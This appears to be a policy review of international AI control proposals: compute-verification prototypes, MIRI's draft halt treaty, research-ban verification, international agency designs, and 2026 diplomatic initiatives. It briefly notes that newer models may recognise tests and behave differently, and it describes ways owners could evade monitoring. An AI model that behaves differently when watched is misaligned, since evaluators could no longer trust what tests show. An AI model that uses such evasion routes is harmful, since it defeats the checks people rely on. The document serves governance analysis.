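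Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose limiting data transfer to one megabyte a second. Text, image and video generation all stayed below this limit, though image generation came close at 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded it, so inspectors would need to allow exceptions, which a cheater might exploit. They also tried a training method designed to send less data between servers. It cut the total from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take 28 hours to send at the limit.

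This approach protects secrets well because the monitor counts data without reading it. But the prototype's monitor was software running on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner could alter it. Other training methods may need even less communication.

Two companies are working on fuller systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but gives no results. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on 16 H100s at a government-funded institute. This setup is more convincing than a company testing its own product, because the institute's own team will try to break the system without showing Lucid its test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

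Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would be useful progress, but 10% of the computing done in a year at a site with 100,000 H100s is more than a full training run of 10^26 FLOP. Estimates with that much error wouldn't be enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run without other checks.

None of these projects has tested a complete system at the scale of a frontier data centre. None has fitted taps throughout a site with 100,000 chips, repeated part of a frontier training run for a suspicious inspector, or run a computer that two rival governments both trust. Lucid says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is unsolved, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and proving that they are all installed correctly. It also reports Amodo's assessment that the security of the re-running computers and the physical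 security of sites are behind schedule, and that nobody has begun hostile testing of re-running.

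## A halt on more capable AI and limits on research

The most demanding proposal for controlling AI would stop anyone from training more capable general models, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have written it as a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They expect companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at every mental task, before anyone knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. They think it would then plausibly cause human extinction.

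For legal purposes, the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### What the draft would forbid

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
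| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

The 10^24 limit is strict. The largest known training run in mid-2026 used about 500 times as much, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

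Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and house it at a declared site within 120 days. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

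Inspectors would then monitor how the registered chips were used, with methods such as reading power use and rerunning workloads. If those methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Nobody has yet shown such checks working at a frontier data centre, so this rule could at first shut down a lot of permitted computing.

### What 16 unregistered chips could do

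A cluster of exactly 16 H100s would not need to be registered. Scher and colleagues assume that its owner trains at low precision, which roughly doubles the chips' speed, and uses half their capacity. Each chip then performs about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and the cluster 1.58 × 10^16. The time needed to reach the main limit is:

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

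At standard precision and 40% of capacity, the run would take about five years. Either way, a secret run on one such cluster would be impractical, as the draft is meant to ensure.

The limit on further training is easier to break. The same 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, and their owner could start from a powerful model that anyone can download. The chips would not have enough memory to retrain the largest models in the usual way, but they would have enough for smaller ones.

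Clusters somewhat above the registration limit would also be hard to find. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could locate 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

### The United States and China in charge

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to every decision. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections, and its director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency. The tighter limit would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it.

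Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members. The Council could amend the treaty without their consent.

The Council would also have to approve each challenge inspection unanimously, after which the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues call these inspections critical, but under their rule the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem by requiring a large majority to stop an inspection. The MIRI draft instead relies on the two powers to investigate each other with their own intelligence services, and gives both everything the inspectors learn.

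A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member taking the action would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate.

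The draft cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but it is a discouraging one because inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. A promise not to retaliate would also offer little assurance if one nuclear power bombed another's data centres.

Countries outside the treaty normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member states. They too would face Protective Actions if they tried to build superintelligence. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

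A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. They mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

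Better algorithms and training data steadily weaken any compute limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 × r^t FLOP today.

Estimates of r vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives a similar figure from the falling prices of open models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of 6 for modern models but uses 3 to be cautious. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, though the median across its capability levels is 16. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The researcher who made that guess warns that the guess could change from day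 to day.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after 3 years | After 5 years | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10^24 FLOP model after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3× | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 27 days | 3 days |
| 10× | 10^27 | 10^29 | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| 50× | 10^29 | 3 × 10^32 | 8 minutes | Less than a second |

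At 10× a year, a developer who stayed within the limit could match today's largest known training run in under three years, or in under six at 3×. By then, 16 unregistered chips could do the same in two years of computing. If research continued freely, the chip limit would delay more capable models by only a few years.

The bottom rows are hard to believe. Epoch AI points out that gains of 10× a year would mean DeepSeek-V3 was a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released six years earlier and had a fairly similar design. Better training data may explain much of the gain. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, and a halt would leave today's large models available for this. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute.

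Some of the apparent progress may depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and data. In one comparison, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

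If that explanation is right, a cap on training compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the table is too pessimistic. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about larger runs extrapolate from them by a factor of 100,000. Capabilities also kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, according to Epoch AI. Relying on a cap alone to slow research enough would be risky.

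Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold gain, or about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could adjust their limit for steady progress, but a secret breakthrough might make it obsolete before they knew. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and thinks governments would need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months.

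### How to check a ban on research

The MIRI draft would ban research that makes general AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

In June 2026 Aaron Scher, the draft's first author, examined how countries could verify such a ban in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which MIRI describes as early work. He lists 28 mechanisms:

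| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Known organisations that could break the ban | 12 | AI tools that review code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, monitoring of what people ask AI models to do |
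| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of models that can do AI research |

Scher acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. In one of these, national leaders would publicly declare that secret AI research is a serious offence. He ranks the rest by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, and doesn't estimate how often any of them would catch a violator.

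Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would work best against secret projects, and automated reviews of code and AI use would work best against known organisations. He also favours checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might invent a better algorithm on a few chips but need a large, monitored cluster to exploit it, and inspectors could catch it there. This check would fail if the laboratory also had a large secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem.

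Small experiments are difficult to police. Scher cites Barnett's study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took less computing capacity than 8 H100s, half the draft's registration limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

However, an experiment that small may not show whether an idea matters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. A researcher has to test such an algorithm at several scales to discover its value. A secret team with eight chips could therefore produce many ideas but would struggle to identify the best.

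The law would also deter many people. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, it would fall from 10× a year to at most about 1.26× a year, and a tenfold gain would take at least ten years. Both the guess and the assumption of proportional slowing are very uncertain, but they show how a ban could help the chip limit last even if some research continued.

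### Whistleblowers and interviews

The draft would void contracts that stop people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers. The US financial regulator gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a government might see payments from a rival as bribes to betray it.

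The practical difficulty for whistleblowers is getting a message out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a cheating government could block or alter their messages and punish them. One solution is to have every employee meet the inspectors for the same length of time, so that nobody can tell who spoke up. That would work for a research team but would be impractical for TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. The parties could also agree in advance on what whistleblowers may reveal, so that a whistleblower could describe a violation without handing over a model or its code.

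Inspectors could interview researchers routinely, because relatively few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. A researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but this would weaken the evidence, because someone who works on a secret state programme is unlikely to admit it in front of an official from that state. Interviews would be more useful for detecting violations by a company whose government wants to uphold the treaty.

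Both methods depend on human researchers. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. People might object less to close monitoring of AI models than of scientists, but copies of a model are much harder to find. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, it was not clear that these could contribute much to building superintelligence. If today's models can, inspectors would have to monitor their use as well as the training of new ones, which would be much more intrusive.

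### Objections to the halt

**Science and civil liberties.** Governments would track researchers' jobs, question them about their work and punish them for publishing some ideas. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop algorithms from undermining the chip limit. They point out that US law already treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, though courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

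The replies leave open how to protect researchers from abuse. Scher warns that governments could use some of his mechanisms for political repression. Under the draft, researchers could ask officials to clarify or change the boundaries of banned research, but would have no independent court of appeal. Their protection would therefore depend on national law, which might be worthless in some countries.

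**Lost benefits.** The draft would preserve existing models and encourage AI built for particular purposes, such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk of extinction, a figure they say many experts accept, justifies giving up AI's other benefits, but they do not estimate how large those benefits would be. The loss could also be broader than the draft suggests. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a halt, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely", though the website describes its policy ideas as first drafts.

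**Concentrated power.** Scher and colleagues reply that the current race is worse, since it might leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This is a serious argument for stopping the race, but it does not justify the draft's particular institutions. Two governments would control the rules, and any other country that disagreed could only leave and lose its large clusters. The Council could admit more members but would not be required to.

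Training could restart suddenly, because members would keep their chips and factories would go on making more. With 100,000 H100s, a government that abandoned the treaty could pass the training limit within hours and match today's largest known run within months. The required year's notice would not restrain a government that had decided to break the treaty.

Scher and colleagues would let the Council cap chip production, and they argue that a research ban would slow the build-up of knowledge. They considered destroying the chips and dismantling the factories, after which a restart might take a decade or more, but rejected this because it would also end the safe uses of AI. They rely instead on inspectors to detect a violation and governments to respond. But with only months of warning, the response might have to be a military attack on a major power. This objection remains unanswered, and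 it grows more serious as chips accumulate.

The length of the halt is also unsettled. Scher and colleagues would lift it once safety research had a years-long record of success, but they don't define success. They concede that even a five-year pause might substantially reduce the danger.

### A treaty that pauses only when the risk is too high

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic treaty. Developers could train models of any size, but models above a compute threshold would face audits. AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and examine each model above it at intervals during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause the work. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management.

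This treaty would preserve many more of AI's benefits and not ban any field of research, but it requires a reliable way to measure danger. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe, and that small changes in a test's wording can significantly change its result. Newer models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

The proposal does not specify how much risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that developers could have to show that the risk stays below a numerical limit, as nuclear plants do. The US target for a new reactor is less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to its core. Engineers can estimate this chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. Two governments could look at the same test results and disagree about whether to pause.

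Secrecy may also prevent an institute from examining the inner workings of models developed outside its own country. Each government would then have to trust its rival's institute to report a danger that could halt the rival's programme.

A conditional treaty's threshold would also weaken over time, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to review thresholds every couple of months. But without limits on research, the threshold would eventually fall low enough to cover clusters too small for inspectors to find.

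The choice between the two treaties depends largely on whether it is worse to block many harmless models, as the MIRI draft would, or to let a dangerous one through because the tests missed it, as the conditional treaty could. With current evaluations, the conditional treaty offers much weaker protection against the loss of control that worries MIRI, but governments would accept it more easily, and it could start with audits that already exist in other industries. It would also apply the same rules to every developer, whereas several other proposals would let an international laboratory train larger models than anyone else is allowed to.

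## Proposals for an international AI agency or a shared laboratory

Any limit on AI training needs an organisation to run it. MIRI's draft treaty would put the United States and China jointly in charge, but other proposals share control more widely or give the organisation a different job. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggested a body that would start as a forum for policy debates and take on regulation as government support grew. The paper favoured giving it the power to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions, because AI affects national security and one country's policies affect others.

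Later proposals mostly follow one of three designs:

- An inspectorate, often called an "IAEA for AI", would check data centres itself.
- A certification body would check whether each country regulates its own developers properly, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed.
- A shared laboratory would build the most advanced systems for its members, which would forbid anyone else to build them.

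### How the designs differ

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, and the UN's civil aviation agency as existing models for certifying countries. Both review whether countries have adopted good regulations, and in some cases whether they enforce them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar system for AI. Certified countries would refuse to import AI-dependent products from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them AI chips.

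The best-known plan for a shared laboratory comes from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Member states would ban all training runs above a set amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP, except at MAGIC. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore.

The table takes the IAEA as the model for an inspectorate, FATF and Trager's plan for certification, and MAGIC for a laboratory.

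| | Inspectorate | Certification body | Shared laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Ideally every country with many AI chips | Countries that accept the standards | Ideally the United States, China and any country that accepts the ban |
| Who decides | A board with some seats reserved for the most advanced countries | Members, after reviewers report | Not specified |
| Who can block | Half the board, or any permanent member of the UN Security Council when it comes to sanctions | A few members, if it works by consensus like FATF | Not specified |
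| What staff may see | Chips and evidence of what they computed | Laws and regulators' records | The models themselves, though each team sees only its own part |
| Who pays | Member governments | Member governments, while developers pay to meet the rules | Member governments |
| What members gain | Assurance about rivals, and perhaps technical help | Access to chips and markets | Scientific results, and later a share of the profits |

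A laboratory would cost by far the most. The 100,000 H100 chips needed to repeat the largest known training run in five months would cost about $3 billion, excluding buildings, electricity and staff.

### Voting rules in five security agreements

Wasil and colleagues looked for lessons in five existing arrangements: the IAEA, the chemical weapons organisation (OPCW), the Biological Weapons Convention, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. They asked what each was for, what powers it had, how it made decisions and what happened when a member broke the rules.

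Four of the five have a body that takes decisions, and their voting rules differ a great deal:

| Decision | Votes needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board declares a violation | 18 of 35, if everyone votes | 18 members |
| OPCW council approves an ordinary decision | 28 of 41 | 14 members |
| OPCW council stops a challenge inspection | 31 of 41 | 11 members |
| START commission settles a dispute | Both governments | Either government |
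| Wassenaar members update a control list | All members | Any member |

The IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest through elections that take regional balance into account. The OPCW also reserves seats for countries with large chemical industries. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI body could likewise give permanent seats or extra votes to the countries that lead in AI. This would make joining easier for the United States and China, but it would also give the most power to the countries that most need monitoring.

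The unanimity rule has worked badly in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists, so other governments have had to coordinate new export controls outside the group. They can't expel Russia because the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member.

Agreements between two countries avoid dozens of potential vetoes, but they depend on relations between those two. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. An AI treaty between the United States and China could break down over Taiwan in the same way, even if both sides had followed its rules.

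The study also recommends strong technical staff, because technology changes faster than treaties do. An AI body would need such staff, but it would also need a way to change its limits without every member's consent. Wassenaar struggled to update its lists because a member obstructed the changes, and more experts would not have prevented that. One treaty proposal described by Scholefield and colleagues would have members meet at least once a year to review the compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, the threshold would be ten times too high by the next annual meeting. Reviews every two months would keep the error to a factor of about 1.5.

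The OPCW can act against violators without the Security Council, as its members did when they suspended Syria's rights. Wasil and colleagues describe that case, but understate the OPCW's powers when they write that it and the IAEA can only report violations to the Council. A major power has less to fear. The United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW has not formally inspected because it found the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". Russia did, however, lose its seat on the OPCW's own council in an election.

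These lessons each rest on one or two cases, so they are better as warnings than as design rules. The warning about relying on trust is the strongest, because the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people.

### When a data centre fails a check

If a member has declared a data centre with 100,000 H100s and checks account for only 85% of its work over the past year, the missing 15% is enough for almost two training runs of 10^26 FLOP. If the owner is secretly training another model of that size, the run will finish within 29 days.

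Under an inspectorate, inspectors would report a suspected violation to their director-general, who would ask the government for an explanation and inform the board. If the board followed IAEA rules, a simple majority could declare a violation and refer it to the Security Council. Sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, so the United States and China could each block sanctions against itself. The IAEA's Board took three and a half years to refer Iran, and even a one-month delay would leave enough time to finish the training run.

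Inspectors could gather evidence faster under the OPCW's rules. Another member could demand a challenge inspection, and the council would have only 12 hours to stop it. Inspectors might then reach the site within days and find out what the chips were doing. They couldn't make the owner switch the chips off, so the treaty would have to require the host government to do that during the investigation.

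Under certification, the country's own regulator would run the check and learn of the failure first. The international body might not hear of it until the regulator reported it or the next review took place. It would then assess whether the regulator had responded properly. A country that had shut the site down and investigated would keep its certificate. If the country had ignored the problem, the members could decide to withdraw the certificate.

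FATF usually gives a country with serious weaknesses a year to improve before listing it publicly. In a year, this site could complete 12 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Once the country lost its certificate, other members would stop selling it chips, but its existing chips would keep working. The threat of losing chip sales would be strongest against countries that import their chips. It would be weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and against China, which American export controls already restrict.

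Under MAGIC, the missing work would be almost 200 times the legal limit. The cloud company running the data centre should have prevented it, and the company's government should be the first to find out. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. That assumption is weak where the company training the model also owns the data centre, as at Google and Meta. The other members would have to check that the government enforced the ban, and could cut off its chip supply if it didn't.

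The MAGIC proposal has no rule for who would vote on an alleged violation, how soon they would vote, or how the accused could respond. It deliberately leaves aside political feasibility and the rules of enforcement. A shared laboratory would therefore still need inspectors to monitor everyone outside it. Any large training run outside the laboratory would be illegal, which would at least give the inspectors the advantage that the designers of the 1946 atomic authority wanted.

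### Would a shared laboratory reduce the danger?

The best argument for joint development is that it would remove the reason to race. A company that pauses to make its model safer may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and a government that slows its companies may fall behind a rival. Miotti and Wasil argue in *Taking control* (2023) that a single project could study how to control advanced AI free from competitive pressure, because a global cap would limit everyone else's training.

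Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the laboratory use the extra time to redesign models about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, until it could prove they were safe. It would then slowly make them more capable, stopping whenever it could not prove the next one safe. Its first products would be specialised scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These cost almost nothing to copy, so every member could have them.

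The proposal's starting point is out of date, because anyone can now download models more capable than GPT-4. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to prove an advanced model safe. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they have in mind. If no proof came, the members would have to keep waiting or accept something weaker, and the proposal doesn't say who would decide.

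Governments could also continue their rivalry inside the laboratory by pressing their own scientists to copy a model or bring home what they had learned. The proposed defences include computers cut off from the internet, teams that see only part of the work, and prison for anyone who leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the United States had tested one. The threat of prison would also do little to deter a scientist whose own government has asked for the secret and will protect them.

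Critics' strongest argument is that a shared laboratory could speed up the work it is meant to restrain. It would bring together the best researchers and many chips. With a million H100s, it could perform 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as the largest known training run, in about 29 days. Its safety research could also be dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a leaked method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much more capable.

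A limit on the laboratory would answer part of this objection. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposed Joint AI Safety Laboratory that would be the only body allowed to train models above 10^23 FLOP, with a ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies have already used 20 times that ceiling in a single training run. Another plan, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would send work above a "tolerable" level of risk to a joint laboratory and forbid anything "unacceptable" until better safeguards existed. A compute ceiling is easier to check than a level of risk, but either would restrain the laboratory more reliably than letting it decide when to stop.

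A monopoly on the most capable AI would also concentrate a great deal of power. *Taking control* replies that MAGIC would allow democratic oversight, and that without it a few companies make the decisions about such AI. But how democratic MAGIC would be depends on its members and its voting rules, and it has no voting rules yet. One variant would divide the work among up to ten laboratories, each with its own scientific leadership. No single team would then control everything, but the members would have more sites to protect from theft.

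The countries that lead in AI would also have to share their advantage. Smaller countries have a good reason to join, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out, because they have little influence over AI now and may suffer some of its worst effects. The United States would gain much less from access to a shared laboratory, because its companies already build the best models. To join, it would have to value an end to the race more than the chance to win it.

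### What CERN and Intelsat can show

People often call for a "CERN for AI", modeled on the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded near Geneva in 1954. Each CERN member has one vote and pays according to its national income. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, but a laboratory for dangerous AI would have to keep many of its results secret.

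CERN's members also had a reason to share, since few of them could afford such large machines alone. Hausenloy and colleagues note that no single nation could replicate ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, because of its cost and complexity. AI lacks this reason to share because several companies can each afford to train a frontier model. MAGIC's monopoly would therefore have to depend on law and inspection.

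Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a closer match because one country had a large lead and agreed to share it. In 2025, Forethought proposed it as a model for AI. An American company held 61% of the votes at first. From 1973, no member could cast more than 40%, and important decisions needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three board members. The United States could therefore block most proposals, but not one that almost everyone else supported.

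Such a voting cap could suit AI. If votes followed the AI compute sold since 2022, the United States would have 72% and China about 10%, so a 40% cap would stop the United States from deciding everything alone. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a competing satellite organisation in 1971. Intelsat is good evidence that a leader will share technology with its allies, but it gives no reason to expect the same between rivals. A shared AI laboratory without China as a member would still be in a race with it.

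### What governments had agreed by late 2026

No government has yet joined an AI body of any of these three kinds. The closest thing to an endorsement is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it when Finland published it on 21 September. The countries include the Netherlands, home of ASML, but not the United States, China, Taiwan or South Korea.

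The UN's two new AI bodies cannot conduct inspections or impose rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence for all countries, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives them a place to discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July. The panel warned that day that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

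On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a common framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of advanced models, but he has not proposed a limit on training. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to see it through. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks".

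Participants in Barbados also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries with few of their own. A treaty could offer access to these pools as a reward for joining, and inspectors would have only a few shared centres to visit.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security goes into more detail about what companies should do. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that agreed it on 9 November. In the text that the Dutch government published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to:

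- build a common framework for testing frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results;
- share information about serious incidents, including losses of control;
- offer whistleblowers confidential channels, which is a task for governments;
- install ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use, which is a task for developers.

The promise on shutdowns matters most for international control because it covers models that a company has not released. But developers would support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and nobody is responsible for checking whether they keep their promises. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The texts that governments published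 also differ. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word from that passage.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

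Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles to gain access to markets. Conditional market access is also the main tool of the certification design, which applies it to countries instead. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted governments to have a more direct power, a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. The Paris text includes neither proposal.

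## A slowdown agreed between the United States and China

The UN and Paris initiatives try to bring in dozens of countries. Under a narrower proposal, the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, would slow the riskiest work together and let everything else continue. Employees of the companies doing that work called for preparations in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026.

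### What the employees asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

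The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this helped it attract so many names, because people could sign without agreeing on when a slowdown would be justified. The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. In an early tally, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The letter is therefore good evidence that senior researchers are worried, but it doesn't show much about what their colleagues think.

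Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it played down the risk that AI destroys civilisation. The vagueness probably won signatures, but it left others to work out what pacing would involve.

### An if-then definition of pacing

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that preparing to pace it is a good response.

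IFP found empirical support for the first claim. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. But in August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in overall progress, so partial automation had not clearly accelerated it. Epoch AI reported in its November *Epoch Brief* that a new Anthropic model had beaten the earlier trend, though one model is limited evidence.

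The other two claims are supported more by argument than by measurement. IFP thinks the dangers are plausible enough to justify preparing for them, provided the measures cost little or would bring other benefits even if the dangers never appear.

IFP defines pacing as a conditional rule. Governments would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving users, building applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. IFP's example thresholds include a set rate of improvement between models and a set amount of harm from models that act against their developers' wishes.

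Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP wants to prevent daily jumps as large as the one brought by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

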